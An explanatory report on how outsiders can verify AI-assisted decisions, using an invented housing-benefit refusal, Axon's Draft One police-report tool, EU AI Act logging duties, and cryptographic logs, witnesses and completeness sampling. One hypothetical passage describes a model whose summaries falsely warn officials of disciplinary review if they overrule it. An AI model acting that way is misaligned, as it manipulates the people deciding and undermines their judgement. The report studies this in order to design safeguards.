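# Verifying AI-Assisted Decisions from Outside: Records, Audits and Assurances Against Manipulation

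## What an AI-assisted decision record is and what it means to verify it

An *AI-assisted decision* is a decision about a person or organisation in which someone used the output of an AI system, whether or not a human made the final choice. Councils make such decisions about benefits, banks about loans, and foundations about grants. Police officers also make them when they draft reports with AI. The person affected usually sees the outcome and perhaps a sentence of explanation. The rest of the process happens inside the organisation, and partly inside the company that supplied the model. Verifying the decision from outside means finding out whether it was made the way the organisation claims, using evidence that does not rest on the organisation's word alone.

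The AI output and the decision are separate. *Definitions*, a guidance page from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, sorts outputs into predictions (an applicant will not default on a loan), recommendations and classifications (an email is spam). In a fully automated system, the output leads directly to the action. In other systems, a human considers the output alongside other information and then acts, which is called having a human in the loop. In that case, an outsider who has established what the model produced still does not know why the human acted as they did.

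The *operator* is the organisation that uses the AI and is accountable for the decision. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model; a bank that trains its own credit model is both. An *outside reviewer* is a person or body that checks the decision and that neither the operator nor the provider controls. Reviewers have varying levels of access, but they count as outsiders because they are independent. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests calling it an "evaluation" rather than an "audit" when a product team checks its own system.

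The *decision record* is everything the operator keeps about one decision: the inputs, the AI output, what the humans did, the outcome and when each step happened. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat an automated decision as a process with human and technical parts that starts before the decision and continues after it. On that view, the record of a single refusal may have to refer to the earlier choice of model and the later appeal. Laws in several fields require operators to keep some of this information, but rarely all of it.

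### A refused housing-benefit claim

In an invented case, a city council pays housing benefit to tenants on low incomes. Its rules count wages and other regular income but not loans. Ms Hale applies on 2 March with a tenancy agreement, six months of bank statements and a letter from her brother. The statements show three payments of £600 from him, and he explains in the letter that they are a loan.

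The council (the operator) rents a language model from a software company (the provider), and the model condenses the file into half a page. The summary lists the three payments as income, omits the letter and ends by recommending refusal. An official opens the summary at 10:14 on 9 March. At 10:18 he clicks "refuse" and enters "income above the limit" as his reason. A full decision record would hold the application with its attachments, the summary, the model version, the official's actions with their times, his reason and the letter sent to Ms Hale.

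Ms Hale's lawyer wants to check this one file to see what the official had in front of him and whether he acted on the reason given in the letter. A regulator wants to check the council's public statement that an official reviews every refusal, and so needs all the refusals, including any that the council would rather not hand over. A university researcher wants to know whether officials refuse more people because the model recommends refusal. The researcher needs a set of comparable claims on which the model gave different advice, or none, and doesn't need Ms Hale's name.

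### A true record and a right decision

Verifying a record does not establish that the decision was sound, though the two are easily confused. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) uses separate terms for them. A record has *fidelity* if its statements about the decision are true, meaning that the official considered the listed evidence, applied the cited rule, and wrote the entry when its date implies. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right, including whether the rule was appropriate and the evidence strong enough.

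In Ms Hale's case as told so far, the record is faithful but the decision is bad. The file contains the brother's letter, the summary that omits it, and the two times, four minutes apart. Even without having been present, her lawyer can apply the council's rule to its own evidence, reach a different answer and show where things went wrong.

Suppose instead that the brother is Ms Hale's employer, the payments were wages and the letter is a fabrication. The official telephoned the brother's firm, learned this and refused the claim, but made no note of the call. The form required an entry under "checks carried out", so he typed that he had compared all six months of bank statements, though he never opened them. The refusal is right, but this record of how he reached it is false. A reviewer who believes it will think the council checked the statements, and will not discover that the office relies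 on unrecorded telephone calls.

The two faults call for different remedies, as two specimen records that Brandes constructed show. The first reports a split vote on a disputed dataset label as unanimous. The second truthfully documents a system's use of a computer rule that flags changes made to a clinical trial after enrolment began, but the system wrongly applied the rule to a change made before enrolment. Both records pass every automatic check that Brandes devised. A careful reader can still catch the mistake in the clinical-trial record by comparing the dates. Even a careful reader cannot detect the false vote from the record alone, because any procedure that looks only at the record must give the same answer for a true record and a false one of the same form. The reviewer has to consult the underlying documents or a second record whose author the decider does not control. For the official's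 invented comparison of bank statements, the access log of the server that stores them would be enough.

A faithful record can show that a rule was applied correctly without showing that the rule is a good one. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the term *procedural regularity* for decisions made under an announced set of rules, applied consistently in each case, and they warn that this does not make the rules good policy. For example, a council could consistently treat every family food parcel as income. Outside verification can show that it does so, but better records will not settle the policy argument over whether it should.

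### Claim, evidence and remaining trust

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "assurance" broadly, for ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. A narrower sense works better for checking particular decisions, in which an *assurance* is a stated claim together with the evidence for it and whatever a reviewer must still take on trust. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes much the same structure for records of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Each claim comes with the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions behind that mechanism, and a limitation, which states explicitly what the claim does not establish. For instance, a recorded approval can support the claim that someone approved an action under a given version of a policy, but it does not establish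 whether the approver understood the consequences.

A claim also has to be precise enough that a check could show it to be false. "An official reviews every refusal" is too vague for that. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks anyone making such a claim to specify, before the check begins, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would show whether the claim is true and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The council might instead claim that every housing-benefit refusal issued in March complied with version 3 of the procedure, which requires a named official to open the claimant's documents before deciding. The records would be the council's case system, which lists the refusals, and a separate hosting company's log of each time a document is opened.

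If that log is complete and records no opening of Ms Hale's documents before 10:18 on 9 March, her refusal alone contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the evidence must cover every refusal in March, including any that never reached the case system. If the records can neither support nor contradict the claim, Zhao's answer is "undecidable", and the reviewer names the record that would have settled the question. This answer is useful because it keeps reviewers from treating a lost log as a clean one or as proof of wrongdoing.

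Much of the technical evidence comes from cryptography. A *hash* is a short value that a computer calculates from an entire file. NIST, the US standards agency, likens it to a fingerprint and notes that changing a single bit of the file yields a completely different value. If the council sends the regulator the hash of Ms Hale's record on the evening of 9 March, the regulator can detect any later edit. Hash chains extend the idea to a sequence of records. A *digital signature* authenticates the signer and exposes changes made after signing, according to NIST's glossary entry for *one way hash algorithm*, but it is not evidence that the signer told the truth.

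A *commitment* is a published value that binds its author to hidden data without revealing them. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope. The author later discloses the data and an opening key, and anyone can then check whether they match the published value. A hash alone would not always keep the data secret. If the only possible contents were "grant" and "refuse", an observer could hash both words and see which one matched. The random opening key prevents this. The council could still commit to meaningless data or lose the key, in which case an outsider would know that something was wrong but not what.

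Applied to the benefit case, three assurances might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed Ms Hale's record since 9 March | Its hash today matches the one the regulator received that evening | The entries were true when the council computed the hash |
| The official opened the bank statements before refusing | The hosting company's access log | The log and its clock are accurate, and the official read what he opened |
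| The council has handed over every refusal from March | The postal contractor counted as many refusal letters as there are records | No refusal went out by another route |

### Four meanings of "cannot be manipulated"

An assurance that a decision system "cannot be manipulated" may be any of four different claims, each with its own suspect:

- Nobody can alter the record after the operator has fixed it.
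- The audited organisation cannot distort the audit.
- The AI did not manipulate the person who decided, where manipulation means influence that bypasses or weakens someone's reasoning, as opposed to giving them reasons.
- The people being judged cannot gain by gaming the system.

In the worst case, all four claims are false of the benefit office. Any administrator can rewrite old records. Managers know in advance which week's benefit claims the regulator will examine, and put their most careful officials on duty that week. The model's summaries include a false warning that officials who overrule a recommendation will face a disciplinary review. Claimants have worked out that the model ignores any payment marked "birthday gift", and ask their employers to label wages that way. Making one of the four claims true would not make any of the others true.

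Suppose the council starts sending the regulator a hash of every record within minutes of the decision. The administrators can then no longer rewrite a record unnoticed. But the records still cover an unrepresentative week, in which frightened officials accepted some mislabelled wages and refused whenever the model recommended refusal.

Suppose instead that the regulator leaves the records as they are and changes its own method. Throughout the year it submits test claims that look like any others, and compares the letters it receives with the answers it worked out beforehand. Managers don't know when they are being watched, so they can't make the office behave differently for the test. The regulator gets an undistorted picture of how often the office errs. But the warnings and the birthday gifts continue, and Ms Hale's lawyer, who depends on the stored file, may still receive a doctored one.

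A better-behaved model would fix a different problem. Its summary of Ms Hale's claim would set out all three payments, cite the brother's letter, explain which rule is in doubt and contain no threats. The official would weigh this and decide for reasons he could defend. But an administrator could still delete the letter from the file a month later, a manager could choose the week of the inspection, and the summary might rest on wages that an employer has labelled as gifts.

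The council could stop the gaming by taking income figures from tax records and ignoring the labels on bank transfers. Kroll and colleagues observe that people are more likely to game an indicator when it is easy to alter or only loosely tied to what the decision-maker wants to know. Claimants can change a label effortlessly, but altering a tax record is harder. Using tax records would stop the claimants' trick, but officials could still be pressured by the way a summary is written, even if its tax data is accurate.

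The four aims can also conflict. If the council published every sign the model uses to flag a claim as suspicious, Ms Hale's lawyer could check whether it had treated her like everyone else, but dishonest claimants would also learn what to avoid. Kroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty with tax audits, where the signs of evasion become less useful once evaders learn them. A commitment partly solves this problem. The council seals its list of signs before the March claims arrive and later opens it for the regulator alone. The regulator can then confirm that nobody added a sign to fit Ms Hale, though her lawyer has to trust the regulator because he or she can't see the list.

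## What the record must contain

A decision record is sufficient if a competent stranger could reconstruct the decision from it alone. For Ms Hale's claim, the stranger is someone who knows the housing-benefit rules and can read a computer log, but had no part in the case and cannot ask anyone who did. Reconstructing the decision means working out, in order, what the council received, what it asked the model to do, what the model returned, and what the official then saw and did. The stranger need not agree with the refusal or get the same summary by rerunning the model. Passing this test doesn't show that the record is true or that nobody has altered it since.

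Many records fail this test but seem adequate in the office because colleagues fill the gaps from memory. The official who refused Ms Hale's claim could explain his terse note in March, but by the time of an appeal he may have left or may confuse her claim with another. To pass, a record needs eight kinds of information.

| Field | In Ms Hale's case | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
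| Source material | The application, tenancy agreement, bank statements and brother's letter, in the form that reached the model | Whether the model had the letter |
| Prompt and settings | The council's instructions to the model, and limits such as the length of the summary | Whether the council told the model to count every regular payment as income |
| Model version | The exact release in use that day | Whether a fault found later in one release affected this claim |
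| Raw output | The summary and recommendation, with any warnings, as the model returned them | Whether the model left out the letter or other software removed a mention of it |
| What the human saw | The screen as it appeared at 10:14 | Whether the official had any sign that a letter existed |
| Edits | Changes the official made to the AI text, or an entry stating that he made none | Who wrote a disputed sentence |
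| Final decision | The refusal, the official's name, his stated reason and the letter to Ms Hale | What the council decided, and on what ground |
| Times | When each document arrived, when the model ran, and the official's actions at 10:14 and 10:18 | Whether the letter arrived before the model ran |

If one field is missing from the record, the others can rarely make up for it. For example, the brother's letter might have been a scanned image, and the model might have returned a warning that it could not read one attachment, but the council's case system might have displayed the summary without the warning. A lawyer who had only the application and the summary would blame the model for ignoring the letter. The raw output and a copy of the screen would show that the model gave the warning and the council's software left it out.

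The record should include the model's original output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. A language model can return different text for the same prompt, and the provider may have withdrawn the version originally used. Blank fields are also a problem, because an outside reader who finds the space for edits empty cannot tell whether the official changed nothing or the system failed to record the changes.

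### Draft One and the missing first draft

Draft One, a product of the US company Axon Enterprise, drafts police reports from the audio recorded by officers' body-worn cameras. A variant of ChatGPT turns the audio, but not the video, into a narrative with bracketed gaps where the officer should add details. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits the report or pastes it into the department's own records system. The police department is the operator and Axon is the provider.

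In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group that opposes police use of such tools, published an investigation based on public records, user manuals and Axon's marketing. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version, and that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

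The loss matters most when a report turns out to be wrong. EFF gives the example of a report saying that the subject "made a threatening gesture". The model has only the audio, so the officer may have added those words from memory, or the model may have inferred a gesture from what people said. The finished report looks the same either way. If the camera's video shows no gesture, a defence lawyer can challenge the sentence but cannot establish whether the officer invented it or missed the model's mistake.

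Axon defended the design in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, arguing that Draft One mirrors established police practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report. Another Axon manager similarly argued at the roundtable that nobody requires an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Draft One involves two parties and so should produce two records, the text Axon's system supplied and the officer's version of it. The word-processor comparison is a fair argument against keeping every edit an officer makes, but a much weaker one for discarding the machine's draft, since no such draft existed under the old practice.

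The other ground was that Axon logs the use of the tool. EFF obtained examples of the log, which Axon had promoted as its main transparency measure. It found that an entry could show that an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting, but not what Draft One wrote.

In 2025, some police agencies had trouble even identifying which reports had been written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which requires a disclosure line in each such report, searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 from about four months. The police department in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request until Axon, the provider, supplied the data from its own internal tracking.

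California legislated that year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, sets out four main requirements:

- each page of an AI-assisted report names the program and states that AI wrote the report fully or in part;
- the officer signs to verify that he or she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true;
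- the department keeps the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report;
- the program maintains an audit trail that identifies the person who used it and any video or audio it drew on.

The governor later signed the bill. EFF pointed out that Draft One, as designed, could not satisfy the law, so departments would have to get Axon to change the product, preserve the drafts themselves, or stop using it.

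Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a new function, planned for release in December 2025, that keeps the original AI draft. The function is available only to US agencies. It is off by default, and Axon says this avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. The guide also describes a report of Draft One use across all of a department's users, which partly addresses EFF's complaint that nobody could list them.

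With the function on, a reviewer can compare the first draft with the final report. The edits in between are still lost, but for most purposes the two versions are enough. The lack of a full record of what the officer told the model is a more serious gap. Before the model writes the draft, the officer can type notes or dictate details for it to include, and a department can allow drafts that use no recording. Axon does not store the notes or dictation, and its audit trail shows only whether the officer provided any. The threatening gesture could therefore appear in the saved "AI draft" because the officer typed it in, and a reviewer who assumed the draft was the model's own account would wrongly blame the model. SB 524, as the committee described it, covers the footage but does not mention such notes. In terms of the eight fields, California has secured the raw output but only part of the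 input.

A department can set Draft One to delete drafts along with the recordings they came from. Axon advises against this setting where reports must be kept longer than the evidence, and a California department that ignored the advice could keep a report but lose its first draft. In Axon's own records system, redacting a narrative under a partial sealing order also deletes the original draft unless someone downloads it first.

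### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk fields include access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas, so a tool like the one in Ms Hale's case would probably qualify if her council were in the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It defines those events by their purpose: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and monitoring it in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must give the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified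 the result. The article has no such list for a benefits tool, and nothing in it expressly calls for the prompt, the raw output or a copy of the official's screen, so a council's log could comply and still fail the competent-stranger test.

Two other articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can override both duties. Deployers that use such a system to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people that they are using it.

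The words "under their control" matter when a council rents its model, because the software company may hold the prompts and outputs while the council holds the log of its official's clicks. An outside reviewer needs both, with a shared case number to link them. The six-month minimum may also be too short. If the council kept logs for only that long, then on 9 September it could delete those of Ms Hale's refusal, before an appeal in November. Her lawyer could argue that the council should have kept them longer, because the retention period must suit the system's purpose.

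None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but for systems intended for public authorities the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A council that installed its tool in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could therefore not have to meet these duties for nearly four years.

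Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft on the same subject. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text supplies the technical content and the European one ties it to the Act, so that a company following the European standard can benefit from a presumption that it complies. The international text had reached its final draft by early June 2026, and ISO lists it as "under publication", with final production steps taking up to seven weeks. The European draft was then still at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies collect comments. BSI published the British version of the draft, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 28 May.

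### Testing a record before anyone needs it

An organisation can find out whether its records are sufficient by trying to use them. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a regular exercise in which a team reconstructs one recent case within a time limit and assembles a small file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, with the limit depending on the risk.

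The file has four parts. An audit trail records the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, with the time of each. A description of the system in force identifies the model, its instructions and key settings, and who approved any important changes to them. A "chain of reliance" traces the information that shaped the outcome back to its source. The last part names the person responsible for review and records what checks took place and what the organisation changed afterwards. These parts cover most of the eight fields and usefully add the system's approval history. They do not separately require a copy of what the official saw, which may matter most in a case like Ms Hale's.

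At the council, the drill might begin on a Monday morning, when the regulator names Ms Hale's claim. By Thursday morning the benefits office has found the application, the summary and the refusal letter. It can't identify the model version, because the provider updated the model in April and nobody at the council noted the change. Bouzoukas's scheme doesn't treat this gap as proof of wrongdoing. The council assigns someone to fix it and repeats the drill on a later claim. The deadline is useful because it separates records that already exist from an account pieced together afterwards. The drill is a better test if the regulator chooses the case, since the council would naturally pick a well-documented one.

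Bouzoukas borrows the idea of drills from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse incidents because weaknesses are hard to see in a written plan, but reports no trial of them on AI-assisted decisions. One successful drill shows only that one case was recoverable. A regulator would need to repeat the drill across many cases before assuming that the rest were recoverable too.

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) provides some early evidence on how much a purpose-built record adds to an ordinary log. It describes a system that chooses between possible ways of carrying out a request and saves a "decision artifact" listing the options, the choice made and the reason for rejecting each of the others. Chernov compared these artifacts with the logs of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects a single proposed software deployment. For each decision, he asked which of six questions an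 auditor could answer from the record alone.

| Question | Decision artifact | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an option available that met the rules? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

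On average, the artifacts supported 6.0 answers and the logs 2.0. The gap is weak evidence of how well either system would serve an auditor in general. Chernov, the sole author, built the system and wrote the questions. He drew the decisions from a public library of software-deployment rules and calls the whole evaluation small. Re-deriving the choice from the artifact, for example, was tested on ten cases and succeeded in all of them. Three of the six questions concern a choice between options, which an admission controller never makes, so its log could not support answers to them.

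The example artifact that Chernov reproduces also lacks some of what his own definition requires. It identifies the request only by a reference number, omits the steps of the chosen plan and contains nothing about the circumstances at the time, yet it scores six out of six. A competent stranger would ask for more, including what a human reviewer saw, though these automated choices involve no reviewer. Chernov's record of the options considered would still help the benefit office. The official could have written to Ms Hale to ask about the three payments, and such a record would show whether he had thought of doing so.

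### The case for keeping less

Storing any field in the list also creates a risk that it will leak. Ms Hale's bank statements show where she shops and who sends her money. If the council copies them into the case file, the prompt log and a saved image of the screen, they could leak from three places instead of one. The council can avoid most of this added risk by keeping one copy of each document and referring to it in the other entries.

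AI drafts also raise a privacy problem because they can contain false statements about people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts a healthcare worker's testimony that an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. Keeping that draft preserves a damaging falsehood, but deleting it destroys evidence that the system makes such mistakes, which the patient may need if the error has already spread to other records. Restricting who can read the draft is better than deleting it. A retained draft need not be public either. California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, as EFF notes in its guide to requesting them, so a first draft kept under SB 524 may be available to a judge or defence lawyer but not to the press.

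Cost is a weaker objection for text than for video. A half-page summary takes up almost no storage, and police departments already hold the recordings. The expense comes from finding, redacting and handing over records when someone requests them, and it depends heavily on how the organisation labelled them. For example, Palm Beach needed only a keyword search, while Lafayette could not produce a list.

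The argument from candour is that people think less freely on paper if a hostile lawyer may later read every false start. This has real force for an official's rough notes or an officer's half-finished sentences, and SB 524 partly accommodates it by treating only the final report as the officer's official statement. The argument doesn't apply to the model's output, because a model has no candour to protect. The note an officer types into Draft One before it writes is a harder case. Axon tells officers to think of this note as an informal memo "for your eyes only", yet the system may turn it into a sentence in a document that helps to convict someone. Once the note is used that way, it is source material, and a record without it fails the test.

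A defensible minimum record would contain everything that went into the model, everything that came out and everything the official saw. The organisation would keep this record for as long as the person affected can challenge the decision, but could discard the keystrokes in between.

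## Showing that the record is unaltered and complete

A council that has kept everything about Ms Hale's claim could still edit the file before her appeal, or could have refused other people without keeping any record of it. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed a record since the council fixed it, and *completeness* means that no decision or required part of a decision is missing. Cryptography gives strong evidence of integrity at very little cost. It gives much weaker evidence of completeness, which requires someone outside the council to keep a count of the decisions.

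### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so the council can send the regulator a single hash covering the whole sequence instead of a separate one for every record. The invented log below holds three refusals from 9 March, with hashes shortened from the usual 64 characters to four.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
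|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr Adeyemi refused, 09:52 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Ms Hale refused, 10:18 | 7c1e | e40b |
| 3 | Mr Novak refused, 10:41 | e40b | b95d |

The computer calculates the last column from everything else in the row, including the previous hash. Suppose an administrator changes 10:18 to 10:38 to make a four-minute review look longer. Entry 2's hash then changes, say to 2fa6, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, e40b, and anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch. If the administrator corrects entry 3 to match, its own hash changes too, which breaks the link to entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

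An administrator can repair all those links, because calculating a hash requires no secret and a computer can redo thousands in a second. Someone else can detect the edit only if they hold a later hash that the administrator can't change. If the regulator received b95d on the evening of 9 March, no rewritten version of the three entries will reproduce it.

Deleting the last entry is even easier. Without entry 3, the other two still match each other, and the log appears to end at 10:18. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, explains that any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Its remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries outside the log.

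In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured this gap in a log they designed for AI agents. They tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last two. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the changes to the final event.

### Merkle trees and checkpoints

Checking a chain requires going through all its entries, but Ms Hale's lawyer has no right to read other people's claims. A *Merkle tree* lets the lawyer check one record without reading the others. The computer hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one value remains, called the root. Changing any record changes the root.

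Suppose a log holds four records, A, B, C and D, and C belongs to Ms Hale. The council gives her lawyer record C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The lawyer hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, then combines that with the hash of A and B, and compares the final value with the root. The council had to supply two hashes for a log of four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. About 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, are therefore enough to prove that a record belongs to a log of a million (2^20 is 1,048,576).

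The lawyer also needs to know that the root is the one the council committed to. A *checkpoint* is a short signed statement of the log's name, its number of entries and its root. The specification *tlog cosignature* includes a sample that covers a log of 20,852,163 entries in a few lines. Because the checkpoint states the number of entries, a council that has signed for 10,000 refusals can't later remove the last one and present 9,999. With two checkpoints, a reviewer can also ask for a *consistency proof*, a short list of hashes that shows the later log contains all of the earlier one, unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

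When Bindschaedler and colleagues grouped events into Merkle trees of 100, their check caught the tampering at all ten positions, including the last. The check works only if the verifier has the original root. A council that holds the only copy of its checkpoints can replace them along with the log.

### Timestamps and witnesses

If the council dates its own checkpoints, others have to take its word for the dates. A trusted timestamping service receives a hash, adds the time and signs the two together, without seeing the record. This prevents the council from writing a fuller set of reasons in November and dating them 9 March. However, the council could still have two versions stamped on 9 March and later produce whichever suits it.

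A similar trick, called a *split view*, is to show different people different versions of the whole log. The council might show the regulator a log in which the official opened the brother's letter, and show Ms Hale's lawyer one in which no letter existed. Both logs pass every internal check, so people can detect the deception only by comparing them. In the Flight Recorder tests, checking the chain and the Merkle tree detected none of ten forked logs, while comparison with roots published elsewhere detected all ten.

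An independent *witness* makes that comparison routine. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When a new checkpoint arrives, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. One witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but readers need signatures from several to rule out split views. If the regulator and the lawyer each require signatures from three of five witnesses, at least one witness must be in both groups, and an honest witness would not sign both versions.

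Once a log has split, the council can never merge the two versions, because every later hash depends on the entries that differ. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard for publishing messaging users' encryption keys, relies on this because an operator that hides entries from some users creates a permanent split, which is easy to detect.

Witnesses do not check the contents of entries, so somebody else has to. They would countersign a log full of invented refusals as long as nobody had altered earlier entries. Existing witness networks also serve a different purpose from the council's. The logs that transparency.dev lists mostly record software, including Android releases and modules for the Go programming language. Its network had 15 purpose-built devices held by custodians around the world, but a single team, TrustFabric, was responsible for all of them.

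A public blockchain can also hold the roots, so that two organisations in dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried this with one root per 100 events. From fees on a test network, they projected a cost of $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum chain, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They concede that a timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the organisations have agreed on an auditor. A council already has a regulator, and could email it a checkpoint every evening. Entries made since the last email would remain open to tampering, so the interval should be short.

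### Decisions that never reached the log

Suppose an official refuses a claim by telephone and enters nothing in the log. Every hash in the log is still correct. Zhao proves that checking the log cannot reveal the omission, because the log, its signatures and any outside checkpoints would be exactly the same if the call had never taken place.

Numbering events helps a little in showing that a record is complete. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which recording points number each event as it passes, so a dropped event leaves a visible gap. The numbers cover only channels that have a recording point, which a telephone call does not.

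Checking completeness therefore requires a list that the council did not write. Zhao borrows a method from financial auditors, who trace from independent documents into the books. A reviewer who starts from the log and looks for the matching letters is testing whether the logged refusals happened. To find out whether any are missing, the reviewer has to start from the letters and look for each one in the log. In Zhao's invented example, a firm's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's record shows four. The gateway's record reveals the discrepancy but does not establish who sent the fourth email, because several people could use the account.

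For the benefit office, the independent list could be the postal contractor's record of letters sent. The reviewer should match the letters to the log one by one, because a missing refusal and a duplicate would cancel out in the totals. Another source is a signed, numbered receipt that the council gives each applicant. If Ms Hale produces a receipt and the log has no entry for her claim, the council can't plausibly say that she never applied. Both lists can miss cases, since a refusal by telephone produces no letter and somebody whom the counter staff turn away may never get a receipt.

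If both lists are in digital form, a computer can compare every item. The reviewer needs to sample only when each comparison takes human work, such as reading a scanned letter or telephoning a claimant. If 1% of the refusals on the independent list are missing from the log, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of the missing ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The reviewer therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. In general, this probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the missing share and *n* is the number checked.

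| Share missing | Number checked | Chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

These figures assume a list much longer than the sample; on a shorter list, the chance of finding a gap is somewhat higher. A clean sample of 300 is good evidence that fewer than 1% of the listed refusals are missing from the log, but if the list has 10,000 refusals, several dozen could still be missing. If the council hid only the ten most embarrassing, the sample would probably include none of them. But one confirmed gap is enough to show that the log is incomplete.

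The regulator should obtain a checkpoint before it draws the sample, and should make the draw itself. Otherwise the council could wait to learn which 300 refusals the regulator had picked and then add any missing entries.

### Four prototypes from 2026

Four recent designs, each by a single author, apply these methods to AI-assisted work. None of the papers describes its design being used for real decisions about people.

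*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) takes the simplest approach, a hash chain in a small software library. It records each step of a task, from the source document through the model's output to a human sign-off, and links each step to those it relied on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds (millionths of a second), 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add the same information to a plain list. This is still negligible compared with a call to a model, which typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

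Nakrani then edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 randomised trials, and the check caught every change. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from how a hash chain works, so the trials mainly confirm that the code has no obvious bugs. Nakrani doesn't say whether any of the 500 deletions removed the last entry, which a hash chain alone can't detect. AuditWeave also has no outside copy of the latest hash, which Nakrani leaves to future work. Without one, anyone who controls the storage can rewrite the whole chain undetected. All the results come from Nakrani's own benchmarks.

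A chain can't protect an entry that never reached the disk. Computers often hold new data briefly in memory before writing it to permanent storage, and a power cut before it is written destroys it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, asks when a program can truthfully tell its user that a record exists. The resulting prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, returns a signed receipt stating whether the record had reached storage by the time the program replied.

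On one Apple computer, the version that did not wait for the disk had a median delay of 141.9 microseconds and handled 27,193 requests a second. Waiting raised the delay to 16.0 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 242 requests a second. This slowdown of more than a hundredfold would matter to a busy online service but not to a benefit office, where nobody would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds per decision. The receipt also helps the claimant. If Ms Hale kept hers, she could challenge the council to produce the matching record.

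Beshane acknowledges that an earlier RuntimeGuard-AI paper reported performance that its released prototype did not reproduce, treats this as a failure of design, and starts again with a smaller prototype. The new prototype still can't detect an operator who restores an older but valid copy of the entire log. It also can't stop the holder of the signing key from dropping recent records or showing different logs to different people. Beshane tested it on one machine with one simple rule and reports no trial by anyone else.

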